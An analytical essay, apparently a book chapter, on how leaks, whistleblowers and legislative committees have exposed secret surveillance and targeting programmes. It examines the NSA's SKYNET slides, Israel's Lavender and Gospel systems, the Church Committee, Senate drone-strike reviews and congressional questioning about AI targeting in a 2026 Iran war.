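Seymour Hersh relied on people rather than documents when he reported in The New York Times on 22 December 1974 that the CIA, which the law bars from internal security work, had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. A presidential commission later found that the agency's main domestic operation had files on about 7,200 citizens and an index of some 300,000 names. Hersh was right about the practice and roughly right about its size, but only investigators with access to the files could establish how close his figure was. His story helped bring about the Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee.

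The New York Times's 2005 story about warrantless wiretapping relied on nearly a dozen current and former officials. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau had much of the story in 2004, but the paper held it for more than a year because the White House argued that publication would help terrorists. The paper published it when Risen was about to reveal the programme in a book. So even when insiders talk to reporters, publication still depends on editors, who hear the government's side in private.

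One of those sources, a Justice Department lawyer named Thomas Tamm, later identified himself. He had noticed that certain wiretap applications bypassed the usual process, and a colleague had told him that the programme behind them was probably illegal. But he never had access to the programme and could not describe how it worked. Compartmentalisation limits what sources can reveal in this way, and the 2005 story left out the bulk collection of phone records.

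In June 2013, The Guardian published the first article based on documents Edward Snowden had copied. The article came with a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. A judge's order was much harder for officials to dispute than a source's memory would have been, and the director of national intelligence confirmed the programme almost at once. Readers also did not need to trust Snowden, because the order meant the same thing whoever had leaked it.

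Most leaked documents are less clear than a court order. Analysts and engineers write slides to explain or promote their work to colleagues, who already know what the system does and whether anyone uses it. The Snowden document closest to AI targeting is a set of such slides, and reporters have inferred much more from it than it shows.

### SKYNET

In May 2015 The Intercept (2015) published two NSA presentations about a program called SKYNET, which searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda couriers. Couriers carry messages by hand because their leaders distrust phones, and the CIA had found bin Laden by following a courier.

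The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), the more technical of the two and dated 5 June 2012, describes an experiment in which analysts started with the phones of seven known couriers. For each phone in the country's records, they could measure about 80 features of travel and calling habits, such as how many cell towers it had used. They trained a *random forest*, a model that sends each phone through many series of yes-or-no questions and combines the answers into a score. To test it, they left out one courier's phone, trained the model on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checked how highly the omitted phone scored. They repeated this for all seven. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones picked at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

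Every such model flags a phone when its score passes a threshold. The analysts set theirs at a level where the model missed half of the couriers and flagged 0.18 per cent of the ordinary phones, or 180 in the sample of 100,000. The records covered about 55 million phones, so at the same rate the model would flag about 99,000 ordinary phones.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* and Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) printed that figure, and the multiplication is correct. But Nextgov wrote of 99,000 people, while the slides count "selectors", the NSA's word for identifiers such as phone numbers. Some people have several selectors, and some families share one.

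The figure of 99,000 also comes from the weaker version of the model. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent, or 4,400 of 55 million phones. But that rate is based on only eight phones in the test sample, and by chance alone the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The analysts had also kept only those extra numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns, which is much of what the model was looking for. The new version did slightly worse on another measure, how near the top of the list the hidden courier came.

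Both rates would be tiny in most uses, but they are a problem here because couriers are so rare. Suppose that 200 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. A model that misses half of them would find 100. The first version would also raise 99,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged phone in a thousand would be a courier's. With the second version, it would be about one in 45. That is much better than searching at random and could be quite useful for deciding whom to look at next, but it would be monstrous to use the results as a list of people to kill.

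Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified before war crimes tribunals, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" in Ars Technica, which attributed the optimism to a flaw in how the agency trained the model. A model looks better than it is if its makers test it on its training data. The slides show that the analysts left each courier out of the training data in turn, but do not make clear whether they did the same with the ordinary phones. Even if the analysts did everything properly, the miss rate depends on only seven phones, so it cannot be exactly half.

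The NSA did not have to treat every flagged phone as a suspect's, and the slides suggest that its analysts worked from the top of the list. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected in a random selection of 500. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. It is fair evidence that the model found the sort of people the NSA was interested in, but not that those people had done anything wrong.

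Ahmad Zaidan was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, and he had interviewed bin Laden and received his taped messages. The model gave his phone the highest score of those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, and a slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. The model correctly detected that he moved like a courier, as a reporter who meets militants has to. The al-Qaeda label probably did not come from the model, since The Intercept noticed that Zaidan already had a watch-list number.

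Ars Technica linked these slides to drone strikes. It noted that American drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, and suggested that the algorithm might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". Nothing in the slides supports the suggestion that mislabelling led to deaths. They mention no strike or target list, and they call the results preliminary. The second NSA presentation lists "courier machine learning models" as one of more than a dozen kinds of analysis, with a "human in the loop" to evaluate the reports. An agency that finds a courier also has a good reason to keep him alive, since it can then see where he goes.

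None of this clears the NSA. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of who called whom and from where. The agency refused to tell The Intercept how it used the people SKYNET identified. It may have dropped the method in 2013, or improved it and used it in strikes for years. The slides show that the NSA used machine learning in an experiment to find people worth watching, which answers the first two of the four questions for that experiment. They contain almost nothing about how the results were checked, and nothing about whether the machine learning changed who was struck.

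### The Drone Papers

Five months later The Intercept published a second set of secret documents, the Drone Papers, which had almost the opposite gap. They described how American forces chose and killed people in Afghanistan, Yemen and Somalia, including how officials sent names up to the president for approval. In one operation in north-eastern Afghanistan, between January 2012 and February 2013, air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. The military recorded the others as enemies killed in action unless evidence later showed otherwise.

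These papers reveal a good deal about approvals and results, and about how heavily the military relied on phone signals to locate people, but they don't show what any scoring model contributed. No published document connects them to the SKYNET slides, though a reader who puts the two together could imagine a complete chain from phone record to missile.

The source was Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst who had helped track targets from Bagram air base and later worked as a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law that does not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison. His case may deter people who now work on the agency's part of Project Maven from going to the press.

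### Gospel and Lavender

The fullest account of AI in a real bombing campaign comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'*, published in November 2023, drew on seven current and former members of the intelligence services, some of whom had taken part in operations in Gaza. It described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, that recommends buildings to bomb. One source from the unit that produces targets said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they generated. A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but did not have to spend much time on it.

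The military had already acknowledged using the Gospel. On 2 November its spokesman said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". A former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, had said in an interview that an AI-assisted "machine" produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously found 50 a year in Gaza. The insiders therefore added little on whether the army used AI, but they described the pressure on the people working with it, which armies do not publicise.

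+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) goes further. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had all served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The magazine doesn't give their ranks, but calls one of them, "B.", a senior officer. According to the six, the Lavender system learns from data on known militants and gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be one. Four of them said it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, mostly junior. B. said that 37,000 was the peak, and that the number changed with the threshold score, which the army lowered on days when it didn't have enough targets.

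In the most quoted detail, B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, since Hamas has no women fighters. Other officers then looked at the expected civilian deaths. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

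Lavender's true error rate is uncertain. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. If the other 10 per cent were errors and that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 would have been marked wrongly. But the sample presumably reflected that week's threshold, and a lower threshold would let in more mistakes. The staff could also check the names only against the army's other intelligence, which contains errors too. One source said that the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

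The sources disagree about the timing. General approval is said to have come two weeks into the war, but another officer, "E.", said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped to save bombs. A third said the list did not grow to include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops went in. People working in different places may well remember different phases of a chaotic month. But the number of people the army killed because of Lavender depends heavily on whose account is right, and none of the six sources gave a figure beyond B.'s "thousands".

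The military rejected the story in a statement that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024). The military said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine every target independently.

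The denial about prediction is hard to believe. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, gave a private lecture at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the army first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded from the presentation that the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. It learns from a small set of known militants and a large population whose status is unknown, much as the NSA's model did. The officer spoke months before the war, to an audience he wanted to impress, so he had no reason to invent a system that would embarrass his own side.

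The part of the reply about checking is harder to dismiss, because it may be true without contradicting B. A directive can require an independent examination while the officers on shift spend 20 seconds listening to check whether a voice is male. To find out whether the shifts the sources described followed the army's rules, somebody would have to see how long each file stayed open. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, made the same point about the reporting as a whole, which nobody can fully judge without access to the army's systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army had used the tools.

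The sources answer the first two questions well. The army used AI at the finding step to nominate buildings and people. The sources are the only witnesses on the third question, and their account is specific and damaging, but the army disputes it. They partly answer the fourth. They say the army first decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, whatever his rank, and then turned to software because people could not identify tens of thousands of members fast enough. By this account, the software made it possible to carry out a policy that officers had already chosen. The strikes that the article describes by name and date were against senior commanders, whom the army hardly needed Lavender to identify. No one has publicly linked the bombing of a particular house to a particular score.

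### Leaks that governments allow

Hale was punished, but David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that very few leakers are. He counted about a dozen federal prosecutions for leaks to the media since 1917, though officials disclose secrets to reporters all the time. Pozen thought the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to catch, was insufficient because the government also does little to discipline the ones it could find.

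Pozen's own explanation begins with the *plant*, a disclosure that the leadership wants. A president who cannot officially discuss drone strikes can still have an aide tell a reporter, anonymously, how careful they are. This works only if readers think the aide might be speaking without permission. If prosecutors pursued every genuine leak, readers would assume that any secret in the newspapers had official approval, and they wouldn't believe it. So the executive tolerates some leaks to keep its plants credible. Many disclosures fall between leaks and plants because someone senior half-approved them, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". He adds that a steady trickle of secrets also calms Congress and the press, who might otherwise demand formal disclosure.

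American officials have talked readily about Maven's speed, which fits Pozen's account well, and they presumably had permission to say some of what they told Manson. If Pozen is right, outsiders should expect to hear much less about the software's mistakes. Maven's part in the Baghdadi raid stayed secret for years, but bad news sometimes gets out sooner, as when officials spoke anonymously about the strike on a school in Minab early in the Iran war.

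Pozen wrote before the Trump administrations, and the tolerance he described may be shrinking. In April 2025 the Justice Department withdrew rules that had mostly kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of a Washington Post reporter, Hannah Natanson, while investigating a contractor who they said had taken classified documents home.

### Sagar's objection

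Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, doubts that citizens should want to depend on leakers, even when governments tolerate them. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) he accepts that Congress and the courts cannot reliably control secrecy, so somebody inside has to break the rules now and then. But voters did not choose the leaker or the editors who decide what to print, and can't remove them. An anonymous official may be exposing a crime, or may be using the press to win an argument they lost inside the government, and the public sees only the part of the file that the official picked.

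Sagar would excuse an unauthorised disclosure if it reveals an abuse of power, is based on clear evidence, does not put the public at disproportionate risk, and goes no further than necessary. He also wants the discloser to come forward by name, so that others can examine their motives. He acknowledges that people who give their names lose their careers or go to prison, and that anonymity is often the only way anything comes out.

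B., one of the six officers in the Lavender story, said he talked because he thought the killing would make Israelis less safe in the long run. That motive is plausible, but readers cannot question him about it or ask him and E. to reconcile their dates. The six are also not a random sample, since colleagues who took ten minutes over each name would have had less reason to call a journalist. The army, however, has offered no named officer or records to show that anyone took that long. Sagar's objection is weaker against documents, because anyone could recalculate the false alarms on the SKYNET slides without knowing anything about Snowden's character.

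### Permission to speak

Legal whistleblowing is meant to let insiders report wrongdoing without risking prison. The main American law for intelligence staff is the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. Under it, an employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A separate law lets members of the armed forces complain to an inspector general or a member of Congress. Neither law protects someone who talks to a reporter about classified material.

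The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 originally contained no protection against retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and later statutes added some, but mostly within the executive branch, so an officer who loses a clearance after complaining appeals to other officials, not to a court. Thomas Drake, an NSA executive, complained about waste and illegal surveillance to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff before he spoke to a newspaper. The government indicted him in 2010 on charges that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

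Officials can also delay a complaint before it reaches Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, because the Justice Department advised that it was not an urgent concern. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had found the complaint credible, and he told Congress that it existed. Trump dismissed him the following spring.

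For targeting software, the definition of an urgent concern may be the bigger obstacle. It covers serious abuses and violations of law in an intelligence activity but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". An analyst who saw a colleague falsify a log could use the channel, but one who thought that 20 seconds was too short would have a weaker case if a commander had approved it, because an inspector could call that a disagreement about policy.

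Newer proposals focus on the companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to deal with a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, Congress or their own managers. If the company fired them, they could complain to the Labor Department and eventually take the case to a jury, an option intelligence officers don't have. California passed a narrower law in September 2025. It protects certain safety staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

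Grassley's bill could help an engineer who learned that a detector failed in snow and that the company had told the Army otherwise. It would do less for anyone reporting how soldiers used the detector. Suppliers cannot see the full use of their tools on a classified network, and the bill gives nobody permission to take classified material to the press. The soldiers and analysts who can see how the detector is used would still have to go to an inspector general or a committee of Congress and hope that someone there would pursue their report.

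## The case for legislative committees

An insider has good reasons to take a report to a committee of Congress. Members of Congress may see classified material because of their office, and committees employ staff with clearances. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and a witness who knowingly lies to it commits a crime. Congress also decides each year how much money the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies receive and what they may spend it on. An inspector general has access to classified material but does not control funding, and a judge can compel evidence but has to wait for a lawsuit. Supporters of legislative oversight conclude that only a legislature can both find out what a secret programme does and stop it.

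In 2003 Congress used its control of spending against Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to search huge amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. It ended the programme's funding, but a classified annex to the same law let some of the research continue. In 2006 National Journal reported that parts of it had moved to the NSA under new names. The public believed that Congress had ended the project, though legislators who could read the annex knew otherwise.

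### The Church Committee

Congress used its investigative powers most fully after Seymour Hersh's story about CIA files on Americans. Five weeks later, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate "illegal, improper, or unethical activities" by federal intelligence agencies. Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, chaired a committee of six Democrats and five Republicans. The resolution that created the committee let it issue subpoenas and, by majority vote, publish classified information. President Gerald Ford promised to cooperate. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, the staff grew to 150, and the committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents in about 16 months.

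The work was harder than one might think from these numbers. Two staff members, one of them a 30-year-old lawyer named L. Britt Snider, were assigned to find out what, if anything, the NSA had done wrong. As Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, they started with a paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The Senate's Armed Services and Appropriations committees were responsible for the agency's funding, but each had only one staff member cleared to know about it, and neither had heard of any problem. Retired NSA employees complained about the allocation of parking spaces. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Lew Allen, received the two men politely and arranged briefings, which taught them a lot about the NSA's mission but gave them nothing to investigate.

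In May 1975 the committee obtained the CIA's "family jewels", about 800 pages in which employees, on their director's orders, had listed possible abuses. Two passages mentioned the NSA. One concerned an office in New York that the CIA had provided for copying telegrams, and the other a request to monitor antiwar activists. Snider asked the NSA about the office and waited for weeks. In July he sent written questions signed by Church, and the agency replied that it could brief only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower. Snider could not get the two senators together. In early August, The New York Times reported that the NSA had eavesdropped on Americans' international communications. The agency now wanted to give its side, and it briefed Snider by the end of the month.

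The briefer described a programme called SHAMROCK, in which a courier brought the NSA magnetic tapes every day with copies of most of the international telegrams sent from New York. He said that in practice nobody looked at the ones from American citizens. He did not know when the programme had started or who had approved it, but he thought Louis Tordella, the agency's recently retired deputy director, would. One Sunday in September, Tordella told Snider that the arrangement went back to the Second World War, and that in a few cases the NSA had used Americans' names to pick out their messages. He said that one lower-level manager at a time had run the programme, and that he had sometimes heard nothing about it for years.

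Snider then took depositions from executives of the three telegraph companies. When one company's lawyers objected to every question, he said he would bring in a senator to overrule them, and they stopped. The executives testified that they had assumed the NSA wanted only foreign intelligence. None of the companies could find a written agreement.

The committee had to fight again to publish its findings. Ford telephoned Church and other members, and Attorney General Edward Levi came in person to argue that publication would damage national security. The committee voted to publish anyway, largely along party lines, and Church read the report into the public record on 6 November 1975. In a later, fuller account, the committee estimated that analysts had reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in SHAMROCK's last years. It also described MINARET, in which the NSA searched intercepted communications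 for people on watch lists. Between 1967 and 1973 those lists included about 1,200 Americans, many of them opponents of the Vietnam War.

No leak had revealed either programme before the committee began its work. The press had already published rumours about CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, but the committee found concrete evidence of at least eight plots against Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965. It could not establish whether any president had approved them, partly because officials had deliberately avoided speaking plainly or writing things down.

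The NSA inquiry is good evidence for the value of subpoenas and clearances, but much weaker for the value of controlling the budget. Congress had paid for SHAMROCK for decades without knowing that it existed. The committee had a large staff and a president's promise of cooperation, but it made no progress until the CIA's own list gave it something specific to ask about, as a word on a routing slip had done for Carl Stern. Even then, it needed a leak to get an answer.

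In a television interview that August, Church said that agencies with such technology must operate "within the law and under proper supervision" (quoted in the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee*, 2021). The Senate created a permanent Intelligence Committee in May 1976 to provide that supervision, and the House followed a year later.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

A permanent committee has to decide what to look at when there is no scandal. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two approaches in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In a *police patrol* system, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. In a *fire alarm* system, they set up rules that help affected people notice violations and complain, and they step in when someone does.

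McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints from the public, to "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations themselves. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time examining conduct that nobody objects to, and can still miss the violations that voters care about. With fire alarms, people with a complaint use their own time and money to find violations, and are grateful to the politician who helps them.

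Relying on complaints works for a farmer who loses a subsidy, because he knows what happened and can call his representative. Barakat, the man who lost his right arm in the Baghdadi raid, also knew he had been harmed, and he complained. But he had no way of knowing that software had spotted the vehicle he was in, and no member of Congress needs his vote. A committee can learn from a complaint that a strike went wrong, but not the answer to any of the four questions about AI, so for those it depends on leaks or has to patrol.

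### Three years of drone videos

The Senate Intelligence Committee has regularly reviewed something close to AI targeting, the CIA's drone strikes. From early 2010 its staff met officials every month to go through the strike records, including video. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said in February 2013 that they had held 35 of these meetings and had questioned every aspect of the programme, from its legality to the care taken to avoid killing civilians. The committee also received a notification shortly after each strike, and it had far more access than any court or newspaper.

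But the staff saw only what the agency had recorded and were not trained to interpret it. One of them told the Los Angeles Times in 2012 that he was not an imagery analyst and could only judge whether the CIA's description reasonably matched the pictures. Feinstein said the committee had done its utmost to verify the CIA's civilian death toll, which was typically in the single digits each year. In 2016 the government reported that all its strikes outside war zones from 2009 to 2015, including the military's, had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, or 9 to 17 a year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London, which worked from local reporting, counted at least 380 civilian deaths over the same period.

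Video also does not show who is inside a building. In January 2015 a CIA strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, after hundreds of hours of surveillance had shown no sign of them. Someone who reviewed that footage afterwards would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

The committee had more trouble getting the legal opinions behind the strikes. In September 2011 a drone killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist in Yemen. The Justice Department had concluded in a secret memo the year before that it would be lawful to kill him. Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, asked for the government's legal reasoning for about two years. The White House gave members the opinions because the president needed their votes to confirm John Brennan as CIA director. It let them read the main opinions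 only on 7 February 2013, the day of Brennan's confirmation hearing, and at first it kept their staff out. In March, just before the committee voted on Brennan, it agreed to provide the remaining opinions on killing Americans. The committee's staff had been watching the strikes for three years before its members could read why the government thought it could target a citizen.

By 2013 Feinstein had come to trust the CIA. She said she had seen it use patience and discretion to avoid killing bystanders, and she doubted that the military would do as well. In January 2014 Congress put a secret provision in a spending law to stop President Obama from moving the strikes to the Pentagon. The overseers may have made an informed judgement after watching hundreds of videos, or they may have been swayed by hearing from only one side. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the reviews are secret too.

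The number of strikes is also a problem. The CIA carried out roughly 120 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, its busiest year there, or about ten for each monthly meeting. At that rate, reviewing the 13,000 targets in Iran would take 1,300 meetings, or 108 years, so a committee would have to review a sample. If a software error led to one strike in every hundred, a random sample of 50 files would have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one of those strikes. A sample of 300 files would have a 95 per cent chance.

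A small team could read 300 files, so the number of files alone doesn't rule out routine inspection. But the committee would have to choose the files itself, since the Pentagon could otherwise leave out the embarrassing ones. Each file would also need a record of what the software did, because drone video can show a van outside a warehouse but not that a program moved the van from fortieth to second in a ranking of targets.

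### Wyden's question

A committee that finds something out may be unable to tell the public. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden knew from classified briefings that the agency was collecting their phone records. His staff had sent Clapper the question a day in advance, and when they offered him a chance to correct his answer afterwards, he did not change it.

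The Constitution protects senators from prosecution for what they say in the Senate, but the Senate can punish a member who reveals classified information, and that member would risk losing further access to it. In 2011 Wyden had gone as far as he thought he could, warning that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but hardly anyone could work out what he meant. Twelve weeks after the hearing, The Guardian published the Verizon order. Clapper apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer, and prosecutors never charged him.

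The Church Committee could publish secrets by a vote of its own members. Its permanent successor can also vote to publish, but if the president objects, the full Senate has to decide, and the committee is not known to have ever taken a disclosure to that stage. Members and their staff may therefore know the answers to all four questions about a strike while the public learns nothing. This is still oversight, but voters have to trust that it is done well.

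### The torture study

In March 2009 the same committee voted 14 to 1 to study the CIA's detention and interrogation programme, after learning more about the videotapes the agency had destroyed. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff work in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on a computer network it supplied. Contractors read every document before the staff could. The agency eventually provided more than six million pages, but in 2010 it removed about 920 that it had already handed over.

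The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review that agreed with some of their harshest conclusions, which the agency was officially disputing. In January 2014 Brennan told Feinstein that CIA personnel had searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had got the drafts. The agency's acting general counsel asked the Justice Department to consider charges against the staff. Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. A review board he appointed recommended no punishment.

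Even so, the study is among the most thorough investigations of a secret programme by any legislature. It checked 20 of the successes that the CIA most often credited to its interrogation methods against the agency's own records. The committee concluded that the claims were wrong in fundamental respects in all 20 cases. Like the privacy board's work on phone records, this showed whether the method had changed the outcome. The staff could tell whether a piece of information had arrived before or after the torture because CIA officers had sent cables about what prisoners said and when. A similar study of targeting software would need equally detailed records.

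The committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, almost six years after President Obama ended the programme. The full report, more than ten times as long, is still classified.

### London and The Hague

Other legislatures have had to work with fewer of these powers. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, an Islamic State fighter from Cardiff, in Syria. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members may see secret material, examined the intelligence behind the strike and reported in April 2017 that Khan had posed a very serious threat. But the government withheld key papers that officials had sent to ministers, which the committee called "profoundly disappointing". Without them, it could not assess how ministers had weighed the threat and decided to kill him. It could not compel the government to hand them over, because British law lets ministers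 refuse it sensitive information. As a result, the committee could say that the intelligence was sound but little about how people had used it, which is at least as important in AI targeting.

The Dutch parliament went more than four years without being told that a Dutch air strike had killed civilians. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in Iraq. The explosives inside destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. Later that month the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that no Dutch involvement in civilian deaths was known, although her ministry had by then received an American report that found claims of such deaths credible. Parliament learned the truth in October 2019 from the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC. Ank Bijleveld, by then defence minister, admitted that parliament had received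 false information, and survived a vote of no confidence.

Dutch ministers have a constitutional duty to inform parliament, and parliament can force a minister out of office. But it could hardly use that power against a deception it did not know about. An independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, confirmed in January 2025 that the ministry had misinformed parliament. It also criticised the Dutch for relying so heavily on American intelligence about the target. A few weeks later the ministry found footage of the destruction that it had believed no longer existed. Allies that buy Maven may put their own parliaments in a similar position, because a Polish legislator who asks why the software recommended a target may need an answer from an American company or the US military.

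### What Congress asked about Iran

Congress has better formal powers than either parliament, but in March 2026 the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they knew little about the AI being used in Iran. Adam Smith, its senior Democrat, told NOTUS that Congress did not have enough visibility and that he would "without question" push for classified briefings. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman, was not trying to find out more. "My plate is full already", he said. "I'm not looking for detail like that." Rogers had a clearance and could call hearings, so classification cannot explain his answer. He had other priorities, much as McCubbins and Schwartz would have predicted.

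Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy pilot, asked something close to the first of the four questions at an Armed Services hearing in the first days of the war. He asked Major General Steven Marks, "Are AI systems being used to assist in targeting decisions during this operation?" In the transcript that Kelly's office published as *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, Marks replied that he could not go into depth in an open hearing about LUCAS, a cheap attack drone that Kelly had mentioned, and offered a classified briefing. Kelly had also planned to ask who had validated the systems and what human oversight existed when a drone selected a target, but he agreed to leave those questions for a closed session.

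Kelly then asked whether a person must make the final decision or a system could attack by itself once activated. Marks said that any system has to comply with the law of armed conflict, but did not say how anyone was using drones. Soon afterwards Admiral Cooper said in a public video that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran, so the short answer to Kelly's first question was apparently not very secret. If Kelly got his briefing, he can't repeat what he heard, just as Wyden couldn't.

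Other members called for reviews or wrote letters about the school in Minab. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat on the House committee, wanted "a full, impartial review" of whether AI had already harmed people in the war, The Independent reported. At a Senate hearing on 30 April, Hegseth listed "targeting cycles" among the things AI helps with, according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026). The best-known figure of the campaign, the 13,000 targets, is public because Stanley had to submit a written statement for a House subcommittee hearing in May. However, that hearing was on science and technology policy, and Stanley chose which numbers to include.

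The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing closest to the subject on 16 September. The commission is a bipartisan House body, but it is not a legislative committee and cannot issue subpoenas. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university. None spoke for the Pentagon or a supplier. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI speeds up. That is a serious argument, but the hearing could not produce new evidence about what American analysts had done in Iran.

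*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), published on 2 November, the day before the midterm elections, sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Good questions help, but Kelly's were good too, and a general who is not allowed to discuss an operation, or does not know the details, can always reply that the military follows the law. A committee would learn more by asking for records. It could pick 300 strikes at random and demand to know when a program first flagged each target, when each person opened and approved the file, and which other sources pointed to the same place. If the Pentagon replied that it had no such records, that would also be an important finding.

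### Subpoenas from January

Smith could not have forced the Pentagon to hand over those records in 2026. A House committee issues subpoenas by majority vote or through its chair, so the minority can only ask. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) explains that they can then subpoena records and compel people to testify. Sampson's *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair* (2026) reports that Smith wants to chair the House Armed Services Committee again and has called for closer scrutiny of military operations abroad. If he succeeds, Smith, who said he wanted to know how the AI was used, will replace a chairman who said he didn't.

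Democrats in Congress have many other matters to investigate besides AI targeting. In the *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2026), Smith promises more public testimony from senior Pentagon officials and proposes to revive a subcommittee for investigations. He names the war in Iran first, then favouritism in contracts, strikes in the Caribbean and Latin America, and the use of troops in American cities. He does not mention AI, although an inquiry into either the war or the contracts could lead to Maven. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology investigations that members have promised, sorted under headings such as chips, data centres and surveillance. None of the headings is for military AI.

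The administration may also refuse to comply. *Democrats pledge 'aggressive' oversight agenda of Trump* (Bullis, 2026) reports that Democrats say they will go to court if the White House evades subpoenas. Courts are slow, and the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute an official for contempt of Congress, answers to the president. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after a court fight and a change of president. On the same timetable, a subpoena served in February 2027 would produce a witness in the spring of 2029, after both that Congress and Trump's term have ended.

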